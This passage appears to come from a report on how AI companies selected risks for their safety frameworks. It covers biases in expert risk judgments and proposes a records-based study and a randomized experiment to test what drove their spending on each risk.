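Structured methods may be even less help in noticing missing risks. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the diagram omitted several major causes, people should have assigned about 47% of failures to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14%. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake. A company that gives experts a list of risks and asks what else belongs on it should therefore expect them to underestimate the risks missing from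 the list. The company would do better to ask the experts for their own lists first.

Adding more experts doesn't remove errors they have in common. If each expert's error has variance v and any two errors have correlation r, the variance of the average of n experts' errors is

rv + (1 − r)v / n

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten estimates reduces the variance to 55% of a single expert's, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to about 50%. Experts who have lived through the same pandemic and read the same news may agree closely and still be wrong. Asking people from different fields and countries could lower the correlation, though COVID-19 affected nearly everyone.

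The case for debiasing is weaker still. When Lichtenstein and colleagues warned people that publicity could distort their estimates of causes of death, the estimates barely improved, and no trial has shown that training makes people better at ranking unprecedented catastrophes. For now, the best reason to use structured methods is that they leave a record others can criticise.

### A study that could separate the explanations

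Internal records might show how companies chose their risks. Published frameworks can't settle this, because several explanations often predict the same list of risks. A good study would fix its list of events before anyone opened the records. That list could cover 2018 to 2026 and include every disaster above a certain cost or death toll, every major AI incident, every new law on AI risk and every widely used new test.

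One group of raters would score each event for news coverage, and another would score how much it revealed about what AI models can do. COVID-19 would score high on coverage and almost zero on information about models, while a technical result that few newspapers reported might do the opposite. The Hugging Face breach would score high on both, so it would be less useful for distinguishing between the explanations.

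The researchers would then collect dated framework drafts, meeting records, and monthly spending and staff time for each risk category. They would need the same records for risks that companies considered and rejected. People who didn't know the dates would code the reasons given in each document. A simple model of the spending would be

change in spending = category + month + b₁(coverage) + b₂(information) + b₃(law) + b₄(new tests) + error

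The category term allows for spending on some risks always growing faster than on others, and the month term allows for periods when a company expanded all its testing. A large b₁ would support the vivid-events view, especially if spending later fell without new evidence. We would expect a large b₂ if threat modelling drove spending, a large b₃ if government influence did, and a large b₄ if ease of measurement did. If spending on a category often rose before the event that supposedly caused the increase, something else was responsible.

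Only about a dozen companies have published frameworks, and they all experienced the same events, so even thousands of monthly figures would provide few independent tests. The effect of COVID-19 is particularly hard to measure because the pandemic began before the first framework was published. Researchers could partly address this by comparing what the people who later wrote the frameworks said about catastrophic risks before 2020 with what they said afterwards. Companies would probably share such records only with an independent body that kept them confidential.

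An experiment would be easier to arrange. Researchers could randomly assign several hundred risk specialists to read about a recent natural outbreak, a recent cyberattack or an unrelated subject, then ask them to divide a testing budget among ten AI risks. If those who read about the outbreak gave more money to testing for biological weapons risks than the others did, that would show that vivid events can influence specialists. The experiment wouldn't show what happened inside the companies in 2023. The most useful document for that would be a dated list of the risks a company rejected that year, with the reasons it gave at the time.
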